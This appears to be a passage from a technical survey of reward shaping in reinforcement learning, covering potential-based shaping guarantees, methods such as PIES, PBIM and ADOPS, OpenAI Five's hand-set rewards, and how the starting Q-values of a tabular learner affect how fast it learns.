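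J(π∗) − J(π_F) ≤ w/(1 − γ).

With w = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.01/0.01 = 1. Whether that is small depends on the task. If a robot can earn up to 1 on every step for matching a speed, a perfect return is 100, and a loss of 1 is negligible. If the task gives a single reward of 1 for opening a door, a loss of 1 could be the entire return. An agent that hovers by the handle forever and collects 0.01 per step earns a discounted total of 1, the same as opening the door at once.

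If a task can end, the agent receives no added reward after it ends, so the range of added rewards has to include zero. A constant bonus of 0.01 per step therefore gives a range of width 0.01 instead of zero.

For realistic reward functions, the bound is usually too loose to help. The direct terms that Jeon and colleagues use for orientation, height and joint positions can add from 0 to 11 per step, while matching the commanded speeds earns at most 15. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,100, compared with a maximum of 1,500 from speed tracking. The actual loss may be far smaller, since the fastest way to run may also be fairly upright, but the bound can't reflect this.

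The bound also doesn't account for shaping rewards that cancel out. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100 on state B, the shaping rewards in the loop range from −100 to 90, which gives a bound of 1,900, although the true loss is zero. The bound is most useful for small bonuses in tasks where the true reward is frequent and large.

### Looking less far ahead

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, study a deliberate version of this trade. They start with a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the best return available from each state. They then give the learner a smaller discount factor, so that it considers less of the future, and use the heuristic to make up for what it no longer considers:

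new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), new discount factor = λγ

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the learner faces the original problem, while at λ = 0 it considers only the next reward and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount factor is about 0.94. This shortens the learner's horizon, commonly measured as 1/(1 − discount factor), from 100 steps to about 17.

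An ordinary potential does not give the learner this shortcut. If the potential equals the best possible return from every state, the best actions have an expected shaped reward of zero and all others have a negative one, so the learner could choose well by looking one step ahead. But with a discount factor of 0.99, it still estimates consequences a hundred steps away. Cheng and colleagues show that, apart from an ordinary potential-based term, their method is equivalent to shaping with the original γ and then lowering the discount factor inside the learner. Their method therefore deliberately creates the mismatch between discount factors that breaks the guarantee by accident in other programs.

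Their main theorem splits the shortfall of any policy π exactly into two parts, V∗(d₀) − Vπ(d₀) = regret + bias, where

regret = λ[Ṽ∗(d₀) − Ṽπ(d₀)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [Ṽ∗(dπ) − Ṽπ(dπ)]

bias = V∗(d₀) − Ṽ∗(d₀) + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × E[h(s′) − Ṽ∗(s′)].

The tilde marks values in the modified problem, d₀ is the distribution of start states, and dπ is the distribution of states the policy visits. E is the expectation over the next states the policy reaches. The regret measures how far the policy falls short in the modified problem, at the start and in the states it visits later. The bias is the performance lost by relying on the heuristic.

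This split differs slightly from the one in the previous section because Cheng and colleagues measure regret under the modified reward, where it can't be negative. If a policy is optimal under the true reward but not under the modified one, its regret is positive and its bias is negative by the same amount.

A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but can increase the bias. If the heuristic is within ε of the best possible return in every state, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

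((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the multiplier is about 35, so a heuristic that is off by 0.1 might lower the return by up to 3.5. The bound is much tighter if the heuristic is "improvable", meaning that in every state s, some action makes the one-step estimate r + γh(s′) at least as high as h(s) on average. Any policy's value function satisfies this, even a random policy's.

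Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten states in which the optimal policy always moves right. They tried two heuristics, the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earns less from the start state, but its values rise and fall across the row as the optimal values do. Using its values led to the optimal policy even at λ = 0.5, while using the short-sighted policy's values did not. A heuristic can therefore greatly underestimate returns and still be useful, as long as it orders the states well.

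They also tested the method on five simulated robot control tasks, with 30 random seeds each and λ rising towards 1 during training. The base learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions. The new method learned faster than SAC on all five tasks, although the gain on one was small and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. SAC did worse with the heuristic as a potential than with the original reward alone.

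Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the potential's poor result: it changes the scale of rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive, and the learner still has to look just as far ahead. A designer might fix the first problem by rescaling the potential, so the experiment doesn't prove that potentials fail here in general. One of the tasks, a hopping robot, provides better evidence for the second explanation, because raising λ above 0.98 made performance drop.

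### Preserving only the destination

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) replaces the policy invariance guarantee with a weaker one. It requires only that an optimal agent under the shaped reward ends up, after a finite time, in the set of states where an optimal agent under the true reward would end up, though it may take a different or slower route. For a robot that has to push a box to a target, that may be all the engineer needs.

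Their theorem covers tasks that pay 1 on every step in a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The designer may replace the zeros with any rewards of at most Δ, where Δ is below 1, provided that the learner's discount factor is high enough. Staying outside the goal region forever earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). If the agent can reach the region within t₀ steps and remain there, it earns at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is therefore better whenever

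γ > Δ^(1/(t₀−1)).

If the added rewards are at most 0.5 and the goal takes 100 steps to reach, γ has to be above about 0.993. The result also requires that the agent can stay at the goal and keep earning. If the episode ended there, the agent would collect a reward of 1 once, while standing still on a spot worth 0.5 per step would earn a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.9.

Schubert and colleagues build the added reward from an approximate plan, a list of states leading to the goal. The reward increases as the agent advances along the plan and decreases as it strays. They simulated a robot that pushes a box across a table and moves at random on 10% of steps, so it can't simply execute the plan. They trained 40 agents with each kind of reward. Some agents with the relaxed shaping succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, while none did after 1,500 episodes with potential-based shaping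 or no shaping. In an easier version of the task, one of the 40 potential-based agents succeeded within 1,000 episodes. Results were similar with a second learning algorithm, where the relaxed shaping had a small advantage on a simple task and a large one on a harder task.

The comparison seems reasonably fair, since it used a potential that worked well, chosen after testing several. But the general theorem does not cover the experiment. With γ = 0.9 and added rewards of up to 0.5, it guarantees that the agent will reach the right destination only if the goal is at most seven steps away, and the training episodes lasted up to 300 steps. A second theorem allows lower discount factors when the agent can always reach a higher level of reward within a few steps. A reward that rises steadily along a plan nearly, but not exactly, satisfies this theorem's assumptions.

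Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that is wrong overall could also mislead the agent. A follow-up, *Learning to Execute* (2021), applied the same idea to many plans at once, again with added rewards of at most 0.5.

### OpenAI Five's hand-set rewards

OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself, is probably the best-known large project to give up the guarantee. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) state that the aim was to win, but they trained the system on a more detailed reward to simplify credit assignment. They modelled this reward "loosely" on potential-based shaping and state that its guarantees do not apply.

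Winning a game of Dota earned each player on the team 5 points. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and a player's death cost that player 1. Players also earned small rewards for experience, gold and health, and they kept their points for gold even after spending it. With a potential, they would have had to give back the points they had accumulated from shaping by the end of the game. The developers chose the rewards at the start of the project from their knowledge of Dota and made only minor changes later. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so a barracks destroyed after half an hour earned about 1.3 points.

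In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These results show that a distorted reward can still produce an excellent policy, but not that the distortion was necessary. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, although it needed much more experience than the agent with shaped rewards. They also set its time horizon to an hour instead of 180 seconds, so the shaping may not account for the whole difference in experience needed.

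The Dota map has three main paths, or lanes, and at one stage the team noticed from the agents' play that all five players tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came along. This earned more reward in the short term but lost them the resources in the other lanes. The team responded with another direct term, a penalty of 0.15 per second for leaving an assigned lane, though a later test suggested that this penalty may have been unnecessary. Berner and colleagues describe the habit of staying together as a local optimum, so the best policy under the shaped reward might not have had it.

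Berner and colleagues accidentally found another mismatch between the shaped reward and winning. While debugging, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. The team had tracked its win rate closely but had not noticed that such an easy gain was available. They think training had not found it because it left the shaped reward about the same.

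### Rewards for walking robots

Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely heavily on direct terms. *SP-HLM* (2026), which trains a humanoid to follow reference motions, combines rewards for matching positions and velocities with penalties for sliding feet, abrupt actions and collisions between the robot's own parts. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) has penalties for tilting and stumbling and a reward for time with a foot in the air.

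The weights vary a lot, even where the formulas are the same. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), on a four-legged robot, gives its gait term a weight of 10 and forward speed a weight of 5. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same gait formula but gives it a weight of 0.75 and speed a weight of 2. The weights needn't agree, since the robots are different, but they are design choices, and it would be hard to argue that either set exactly defines good walking.

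Some engineers now try to use fewer reward terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, write that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune and can make training brittle. They use fewer than ten. For walking, they reward the robot for following the commanded speed, for lifting its feet to a target height and for every step it survives. They penalise a tilted torso, unusual poses, crossed feet and jerky actions, and increase these penalties during training to avoid limiting early exploration.

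None of these terms has the potential form, and the survival bonus changes the task by rewarding the robot for staying up longer. Seo and colleagues nevertheless trained two humanoid models to walk on rough ground while being pushed, and ran policies from their method on physical robots. They present the short reward as a practical advantage because it lets them try many settings quickly and find out what matters on the real machine. Training takes 15 minutes on a single graphics card, so an engineer who sees a strange gait can change a weight and try again the same afternoon. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, which was too long for its team to start again after every mistake.

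## Methods that try to keep both guarantee and speed

One complaint about potentials is that useful advice often can't be written as one. Since 2003, researchers have tried to solve this problem, first by letting potentials depend on more than the state, and later by looking for ways to add any bonus without changing which policies are optimal. Several of these methods speed up learning in small tasks. Results in harder tasks are more mixed, and one of the published proofs turned out to be wrong.

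### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) attached a potential to each pair of a state and an action, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. If the agent takes action a in state s and then action a′ in state s′, its shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The potentials cancel in pairs as before, but the remaining term is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the agent's action, so the shaped Q-values can rank actions wrongly. Suppose going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 9, and the designer correctly favors left by giving it a potential of 5 and right a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then 5 for left and 9 for right, so an agent that picked the larger one would go right.

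To prevent this, the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action, so it compares 10 with 9. This step is also how the advice takes effect. The agent's Q-values all start at zero, so adding the potential makes it go left from the beginning.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended potential-based shaping to state potentials that change during training. Forbes and colleagues note that this preserves the optimal policies of a single agent. With several agents, it preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies that no agent can improve on by changing only its own. The discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to minus the potential at step t, not minus the potential at the start of training.

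### Learning a potential from any advice

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) combined both extensions so that the designer would not have to invent a potential. For example, an expert may want to encourage the same action in two states without knowing whether one leads to the other. If she gives the action a potential of 1 in both states, and there is no discounting, the shaping reward for moving between them is 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer encourages the action.

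Their scheme starts from the reward that the expert would like to add, R†(s, a), and works back to a potential that produces it. The agent learns a second set of Q-values, Φ, alongside its usual ones, with −R† as the reward. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side has the potential form, and on average it equals the reward the expert asked for.

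An agent with action potentials normally has to add them back to its Q-values when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that their agent would only need to add back the initial potential, Φ₀. If Φ₀ were zero, the agent could use its shaped Q-values directly. Any advice would then come with policy invariance, but the agent would have to learn one extra set of values.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for every move right or down, which an agent can keep collecting forever by stepping right and left. The agent that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as it stopped pursuing the goal, while the agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without a bonus. They also tried balancing a pole on a cart, with a bonus for pushing in the direction of the lean. The table gives the average number of steps balanced, out of a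 possible 10,000, in the last tenth of training over 50 runs.

| Shaping | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice as a direct bonus | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential itself | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential did best in both columns. Using the advice itself as the potential worked very badly at γ = 0.8 but well at 0.99.

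### The mistake in the proof

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed that the scheme does not preserve the optimal policy. The 2015 calculation was based on the return from the first step of training, where the leftover potential is Φ₀. But at step t the leftover is Φₜ, so the shaped Q-values equal Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a). Starting Φ at zero doesn't help, because Φ stops being zero as soon as the agent learns from the advice.

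The loop between states A and B shows the consequence. Under the true reward, exiting from B is worth 4 and looping is worth 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the expert wants a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B. Φ learns the discounted value of this advice with its sign reversed, so for an agent that loops forever, the potential of returning from B to A settles at −4.74. The potential of exiting is 0. The shaped Q-values are therefore 4 − 0 = 4 for exiting and 0 + 4.74 = 4.74 for looping, so the agent keeps looping, just as it would with the direct bonus.

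The problem in this example is general. Φ estimates the negative of the return from the advice, so subtracting it from the Q-value adds that return. Once the estimates settle, an agent that uses the shaped Q-values follows the true reward plus the advice, just as in direct shaping. The grid experiment may not have shown the problem because the potential starts at zero and takes time to fully reflect the advice, and 100 episodes may have been too few.

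Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with deliberately bad advice, a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 scheme did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not fix this. Adding back the current potential Φₜ restored the optimal policy.

With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Adding Φₜ back removes the advice once the estimates have settled. Early in training, adding Φₜ back makes a recommended action look worse, because the action's potential keeps falling and the agent adds back the latest, lower value instead of the value that shaped its earlier rewards. In this task, the agent began to find the optimal policy only after the potentials settled, which took about 50 episodes.

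### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent again learns two sets of values, Q from the true reward and Φ from the advice with its sign reversed, but it never adds the advice to the reward. The advice affects only the choice of action. When the agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

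where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The designer sets C, and a larger value keeps the advice in play for longer.

The agent still prefers to loop between A and B while ξ is above about 0.84, and prefers to exit once ξ is lower and its estimates have adjusted. From the episode where ξ reaches zero, the agent learns without advice. If it stores its Q-values in a table, they then converge to the optimal ones under the same conditions as they would have without advice from the start.

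On the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried C values of 5, 10, 20 and 50. Even with bad advice and C = 50, the agent found the optimal policy soon after the advice faded. Good advice helped only a little, because the task takes few episodes to learn. On average, PIES learned faster than the plain learner on the 20 × 20 grid (50 runs), the pole-balancing task (30 runs) and a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill (20 runs).

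Those comparisons show PIES at its best, because Behboudian and colleagues chose C and the learning rates for each task by testing several values. A designer who can train only once has to guess how fast to fade the advice, and the right speed depends on how good the advice is. The tests also used only tables and linear function approximators, not neural networks.

### What a network keeps after the advice has gone

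The original form of PIES updates its Q-values using only the true reward, although the advice influences which experience it learns from. A common alternative is to fade the shaping reward itself, training a network on R + ξF while ξ falls to zero. The agent ends up training on the true reward, but it starts that last phase with parameters learned from the distorted reward. The guarantee then covers only the objective of the last phase, and it would hold whatever parameters the network started that phase with.

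A policy gradient method may not unlearn a behaviour after the designer removes the bonus that encouraged it. Suppose a bicycle agent has learned to ride in circles almost without exception. Once the bonus is gone, circling and slight variations on it all earn nothing if the true reward comes only at a distant goal, so the agent has no experience that favours leaving the circle. The convergence proof for tabular methods does not cover neural networks, and it assumes constant exploration, which a nearly fixed policy does not provide.

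*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an adaptation of PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives points so rarely that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. The adaptation gradually reduced the weight of this exploration bonus, reaching zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered.

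So once the bonus was gone, these networks lost the useful behaviour it had supported, rather than continuing to pursue the bonus. According to Forbes and colleagues, PIES can either preserve the optimal policy or use the bonus effectively, but has difficulty doing both at once. Fading the bonus more slowly might have worked better. The experiment also did not test the original version of PIES, in which the advice affects only the choice of action.

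### Repaying a curiosity bonus

Exploration bonuses of this kind are also called intrinsic motivation. One popular version, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random parameters. The prediction error tends to be large in unfamiliar states, and the agent receives it as a bonus. Such bonuses can distort a task badly. For example, an agent rewarded for surprises can end up watching a television that shows random images.

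These bonuses don't fit an ordinary potential, because the same state earns less on each visit and the network that computes the bonus changes throughout training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* converts them by letting the agent keep every bonus until the last step of the episode, and then subtracting the lot. The method, called PBIM, first appeared in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. If an episode lasts N steps, the last shaping reward is

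−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

The divisions make up for discounting. For example, with γ = 0.9, if the first two steps of a three-step episode each earn a bonus of 1, the final reward must be about −2.35. Discounted to the start, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the final reward is worth −1.9, so they cancel.

At any point in the episode, the remaining shaping rewards sum to the negative of the bonuses already collected. The agent's next action can't change those bonuses, so it can't change that sum. This argument assumes that no bonus depends on later actions, so it covers RND and most other curiosity bonuses but not "empowerment", which rewards states according to how much the agent's future actions can influence.

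Because bonuses are usually positive, cancelling them at the end of an episode may teach the agent to avoid ending it. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that neither the ordinary steps nor the last one is systematically rewarded or penalised. Forbes and colleagues also extended the method to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can cancel each bonus after a fixed delay. With a delay of one step, the shaping reward in the middle of an episode is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ.

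Such a method can help, even though a later penalty cancels every bonus, because the penalty is delayed. Forbes and colleagues intend it to be hard for the agent to notice. Until the agent connects the bonuses with the penalty, it pursues them and discovers useful parts of the environment. This early period is the source of the faster training, while the guarantee describes what the agent should do after it has learned that the bonuses bring no net gain.

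The test used a small maze in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus for each square was a small weight divided by the number of visits in that episode. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step near the goal lowers the return by about 0.005. With a weight of 0.02, a second visit to a square adds 0.01, so the agent gains by delaying. The table shows how many million steps each agent needed to converge, followed by its average episode length afterwards. "No" means that the agent did not converge within 10 million steps.

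| Bonus | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Unconverted | 2.88; 60.5 steps | 6.07; 62.0 steps |
| Repaid at the end | No | No |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.67; 51.8 steps | 1.26; 51.2 steps |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.17; 37.6 steps | 1.18; 37.6 steps |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 1.50; 37.1 steps | 1.19; 38.0 steps |
| Repaid after 1 step | No | 5.86; 35.7 steps |
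| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 2.62; 36.3 steps | 1.67; 37.5 steps |

Repaying the bonus after ten steps made the agent learn faster and find a much shorter route than the unconverted bonus did. But two of the converted versions failed completely at the lower weight, despite having the same guarantee. At γ = 0.99, where the bonus distorted the task less, training converged in 1.46 million steps with the unconverted bonus and 1.67 million with normalised repayment at the end. The figures seem to come from a single training run per setting, with 16 copies of the maze in parallel, so they give little information about variation between runs.

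A second test used a gridworld with a cliff, where plain Q-learning needs no bonus. Over ten runs, plain Q-learning found the best route in around 500 episodes, while an agent with unconverted RND took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. The normalised conversions learned about as fast as plain Q-learning. This shows that repayment can protect an agent from an unhelpful bonus, but that protection doesn't make learning faster than leaving the bonus out.

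### A repayment of 10¹⁹

In the 2025 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, none of these conversions outperformed plain RND, and PBIM never scored a point. At the end of an episode of N steps, PBIM subtracts the bonuses it gave earlier, dividing early ones by γᴺ⁻¹. The result is manageable in a maze with at most 640 steps, but episodes in Montezuma's Revenge could last 4,500. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of such an episode requires a subtraction of roughly 10¹⁹ at the end. Forbes and colleagues found rewards of this size in their training runs, and the agents almost immediately settled on standing still at every step.

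GRM avoids such numbers by subtracting each bonus sooner. In trial runs, a delay of one step, the shortest, worked best, unlike in the maze. But over ten runs each, both the normalised and the ordinary version of GRM scored significantly below RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031, respectively). PIES also ended with a lower score than RND over 20 runs, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

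The conversions therefore kept the optimal policies intact but made it harder for the agent to find a good one. Forbes and colleagues argue that this is partly because potential-based conversions force the total bonus to be independent of the agent's actions, which discards useful information along with the harmful part. In an extreme case, adding a bonus equal to the true reward doubles every reward and changes no optimal policy, but GRM would still cancel it.

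### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would reverse the agent's judgement of an action. The learner keeps one critic for the true reward and another for the bonuses. Let V_E and Q_E be the values under the true reward, and V_I the state value under the bonuses. For an action with bonus F, ADOPS first computes D, the total worth of the current policy minus the total worth of the action:

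D = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

It then adds a correction to the bonus:

- if the action is worse at the task than the policy's average (Q_E < V_E), the smaller of 0 and D − ε
- otherwise, the larger of 0 and D

Here ε is a small positive number, 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in true reward and 5 in bonuses, a total of 15. An action worth 9 in true reward and 8 in bonuses totals 17, so it looks better than average even though it earns less true reward. ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 2. If the same action were worth only 5.5 in bonuses, its total would be 14.5, and ADOPS would not change the bonus. An action worth 11 in true reward and 2 in bonuses totals 13, so ADOPS raises its bonus by 2.

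This doesn't contradict the result that only the potential form is safe in every task. That result applies to a bonus the designer fixes without knowing the task, while ADOPS adjusts its bonus using what the critics have learned about the true reward.

The guarantee also depends on more conditions. An ideal version of ADOPS uses the optimal values, which no learner has during training. The proof for the practical version uses the exact values of the current policy, which neural critics only estimate. The proof also assumes that training ends in a "stable" policy. It needs this assumption because ADOPS compares each action with the policy's average, so a bonus can still make the second-best action look better than the best one if both are above average. If the policy then settles on the second-best action, ADOPS only ensures that the best action looks at least as good. The proof assumes that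 a competent learner will still try both actions and eventually switch to the best one.

Since critics are least reliable early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tried a version called ADOPES, which gradually increases the weight of the correction from 0 to 1. Unlike PIES, which fades out the bonus, ADOPES keeps it in place. Over 20 runs each, ADOPS, ADOPES and a variant of ADOPES with half the bonus all beat PIES (p < 0.0001) and also beat GRM.

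All three scored higher than plain RND on average, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). With three variants and one game, this is fairly weak evidence of an improvement. The half-strength variant learned fastest, which suggests that RND's standard weight was too high and that tuning it might provide part of the benefit. The stronger result is that ADOPS came with an optimality argument and, unlike the earlier conversions, showed no visible loss of performance.

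### Shaping over a whole history of learning

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, redefine what shaping should preserve. They start from the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats everything the agent has observed so far as part of its state. In a BAMDP, a learning algorithm is a policy, because it maps a history of experience to the next action. The best algorithm has the highest expected return over a range of possible tasks, including what it earns while learning.

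A potential can depend on the agent's history h, which gives the shaping reward F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). For example, φ could count the distinct states the agent has visited since training began. The count does not reset between episodes, so the agent has to travel further to increase it as training goes on. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the potentials cancel except for a term that depends only on the empty history at the start. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such shaping does not change which learning algorithms are optimal.

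An optimal learning algorithm does not always find the optimal policy. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed with reliable food, and there is a 10% chance that a nearby bush is better. Checking the bush takes effort and delays the next meal, so if the discount factor is low enough, the optimal learner stays on the weed and never checks. The guarantee preserves this choice, so it suits meta-learning, where a system trains learning algorithms for a whole family of tasks. It is less useful to someone who wants the best final policy for one task and doesn't mind poor performance during training.

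For that more usual aim, Lidayan and colleagues prove a second result, which requires a bounded potential that never decreases. Intuitively, such a potential eventually stops changing. Once an agent has visited every state in a finite maze, for example, the count of visited states stays fixed, and the shaping reward is then the same on every step. A television showing random images could supply new states almost endlessly, so the designer would have to cap the count there.

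The framework also separates the value of what the agent knows from the value of where it is. A noisy television scores highly on surprise, but the information can't help the agent earn reward, so a good potential would assign it no value. The designer still has to work out which information is valuable.

Lidayan and colleagues tested a history potential on a meta-learning problem in which the system chooses between two slot machines, with ten pulls per task. One machine pays out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The potential helped the system learn an optimal strategy. In a second experiment, where the task was to rock a car up a hill, their shaping improved exploration without leading the agent away from the goal. Both tasks are far simpler than Montezuma's Revenge, where methods that had worked in small mazes failed.

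## What sets learning speed when values are stored in a table

Wiewiora proved that, for an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with different Q-values. This equivalence helps explain why some potentials speed up learning and others slow it down.

### Two learners, one sequence of updates

Two Q-learners use the same learning rate. The first starts from a table Q₀ and receives the true reward plus F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second receives only the true reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, each entry in the second learner's table always equals the first learner's entry plus Φ(s).

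The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start, by the choice of the second table. Suppose it is still true before some step, in which the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and reaches s′. Write Q for the first table and Q′ for the second. The second learner moves its entry in proportion to

r + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

= r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

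= r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Φ(s′) can be moved outside the maximum because it is the same for every action. The last line is the first learner's correction, including its shaping reward. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s).

The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between a state's entries, because adding Φ(s) to all of those entries leaves the differences unchanged. Such rules include taking the highest entry, taking it with occasional random actions, and "softmax", which picks actions with probabilities based on the exponentials of their entries. The agents could behave differently under a rule that picked actions in direct proportion to their Q-values. That rule would choose between entries of 1 and 3 with probabilities of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both entries would change the probabilities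 to about 46% and 54%.

Wiewiora's result also holds for Sarsa, and for versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that carry rewards back over several steps. It requires the potential to be zero at terminal states. The potential must also stay fixed, because a potential that changes during training has no equivalent starting table.

### A head start or a handicap

Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a manageable number of states could use the potential as the table's initial values and leave the reward unchanged. Potential-based shaping therefore helps or harms a tabular learner exactly as those initial values would.

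The loop between states A and B shows how much a badly chosen potential can slow learning. With γ = 0.9, an exit worth 4 and Φ(B) = 100, the equivalent table starts at 100 for both actions in B. With a learning rate of 1, the entry for the exit drops to 4 as soon as the agent tries it. The entry for going back to A falls much more slowly, because it depends on what the agent expects from returning to B. Each round trip multiplies it by 0.81, so the agent makes 16 round trips before the exit looks better. At γ = 0.99 it makes 161. An agent whose table starts at zero prefers the exit after trying it once.

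Starting values that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora cites 1996 work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the starting values lie below the true values, the agent may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If they lie above the true values and each action has a predictable result, the number is only polynomial. When the starting values are high, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so the agent moves on to one it hasn't tried. When they are low, the first action it tries can look better than the rest, so the agent keeps repeating it.

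### The optimal values as a potential

V∗(s), the return that an optimal policy earns from each state, is the obvious candidate for the best guess. With this potential, an action's expected shaped reward is Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, therefore call this potential optimal for both credit assignment and learning efficiency, and train a network on related tasks to approximate it.

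The proof supports the claim about credit assignment. Learning efficiency also depends on how the agent uses these rewards. A table-based agent compares actions it has tried with actions it hasn't, so if every action starts with a value of 1, one that earns zero reward will look worse than the untried ones.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and it took a random action 5% of the time in evaluation. The potential was V∗, which should have been perfect advice, but training had not converged after 100,000 steps when all Q-values started at −1 or at 1. When they started at zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took a while to settle. The paper gives the best of the four starting values as 0.01, but this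 is probably a misprint for −0.01, since the paper describes the value as pessimistic about the optimal actions and argues for a number just below zero.

### What the first try does to an entry

The reason lies in the first update. Suppose every entry starts at q. When the agent first tries an action, it moves that entry towards R′ + γq, where R′ is the shaped reward. The entry rises if R′ + γq is greater than q, which means

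R′ > (1 − γ)q,

and falls if R′ is below this threshold. An agent that picks the highest entry will repeat an action after a rise and try another one after a fall. Müller and Kudenko therefore want the shaped reward to be above the threshold for moves to a state with a higher potential and below it for moves to a lower one. Standing still should not exceed the threshold either.

This accounts for all four starts. The table below uses γ = 0.95, as in the paper's later grid experiments, and a goal reward of 1. The starting corner is 48 moves from the goal, so V∗ there is 0.95⁴⁷, or about 0.09. Near that corner, a step in the wrong direction has a shaped reward of about −0.009, while the best actions have a shaped reward of 0.

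| Starting value q | Threshold (1 − γ)q | Entry for a best action | Entry for a wrong step | Result on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Falls | Falls | No convergence |
| 0 | 0 | Stays the same | Falls | Fast, but slow to settle |
| −0.01 | −0.0005 | Rises | Falls | Fast and stable |
| −1 | −0.05 | Rises | Rises | No convergence |

If values start at −1, any action the agent tries, even a wrong one, ends up valued above the untried ones, so the agent depends on random exploration to find something better. If values start at 0, the agent cannot distinguish a best action it has already found from one it has never tried.

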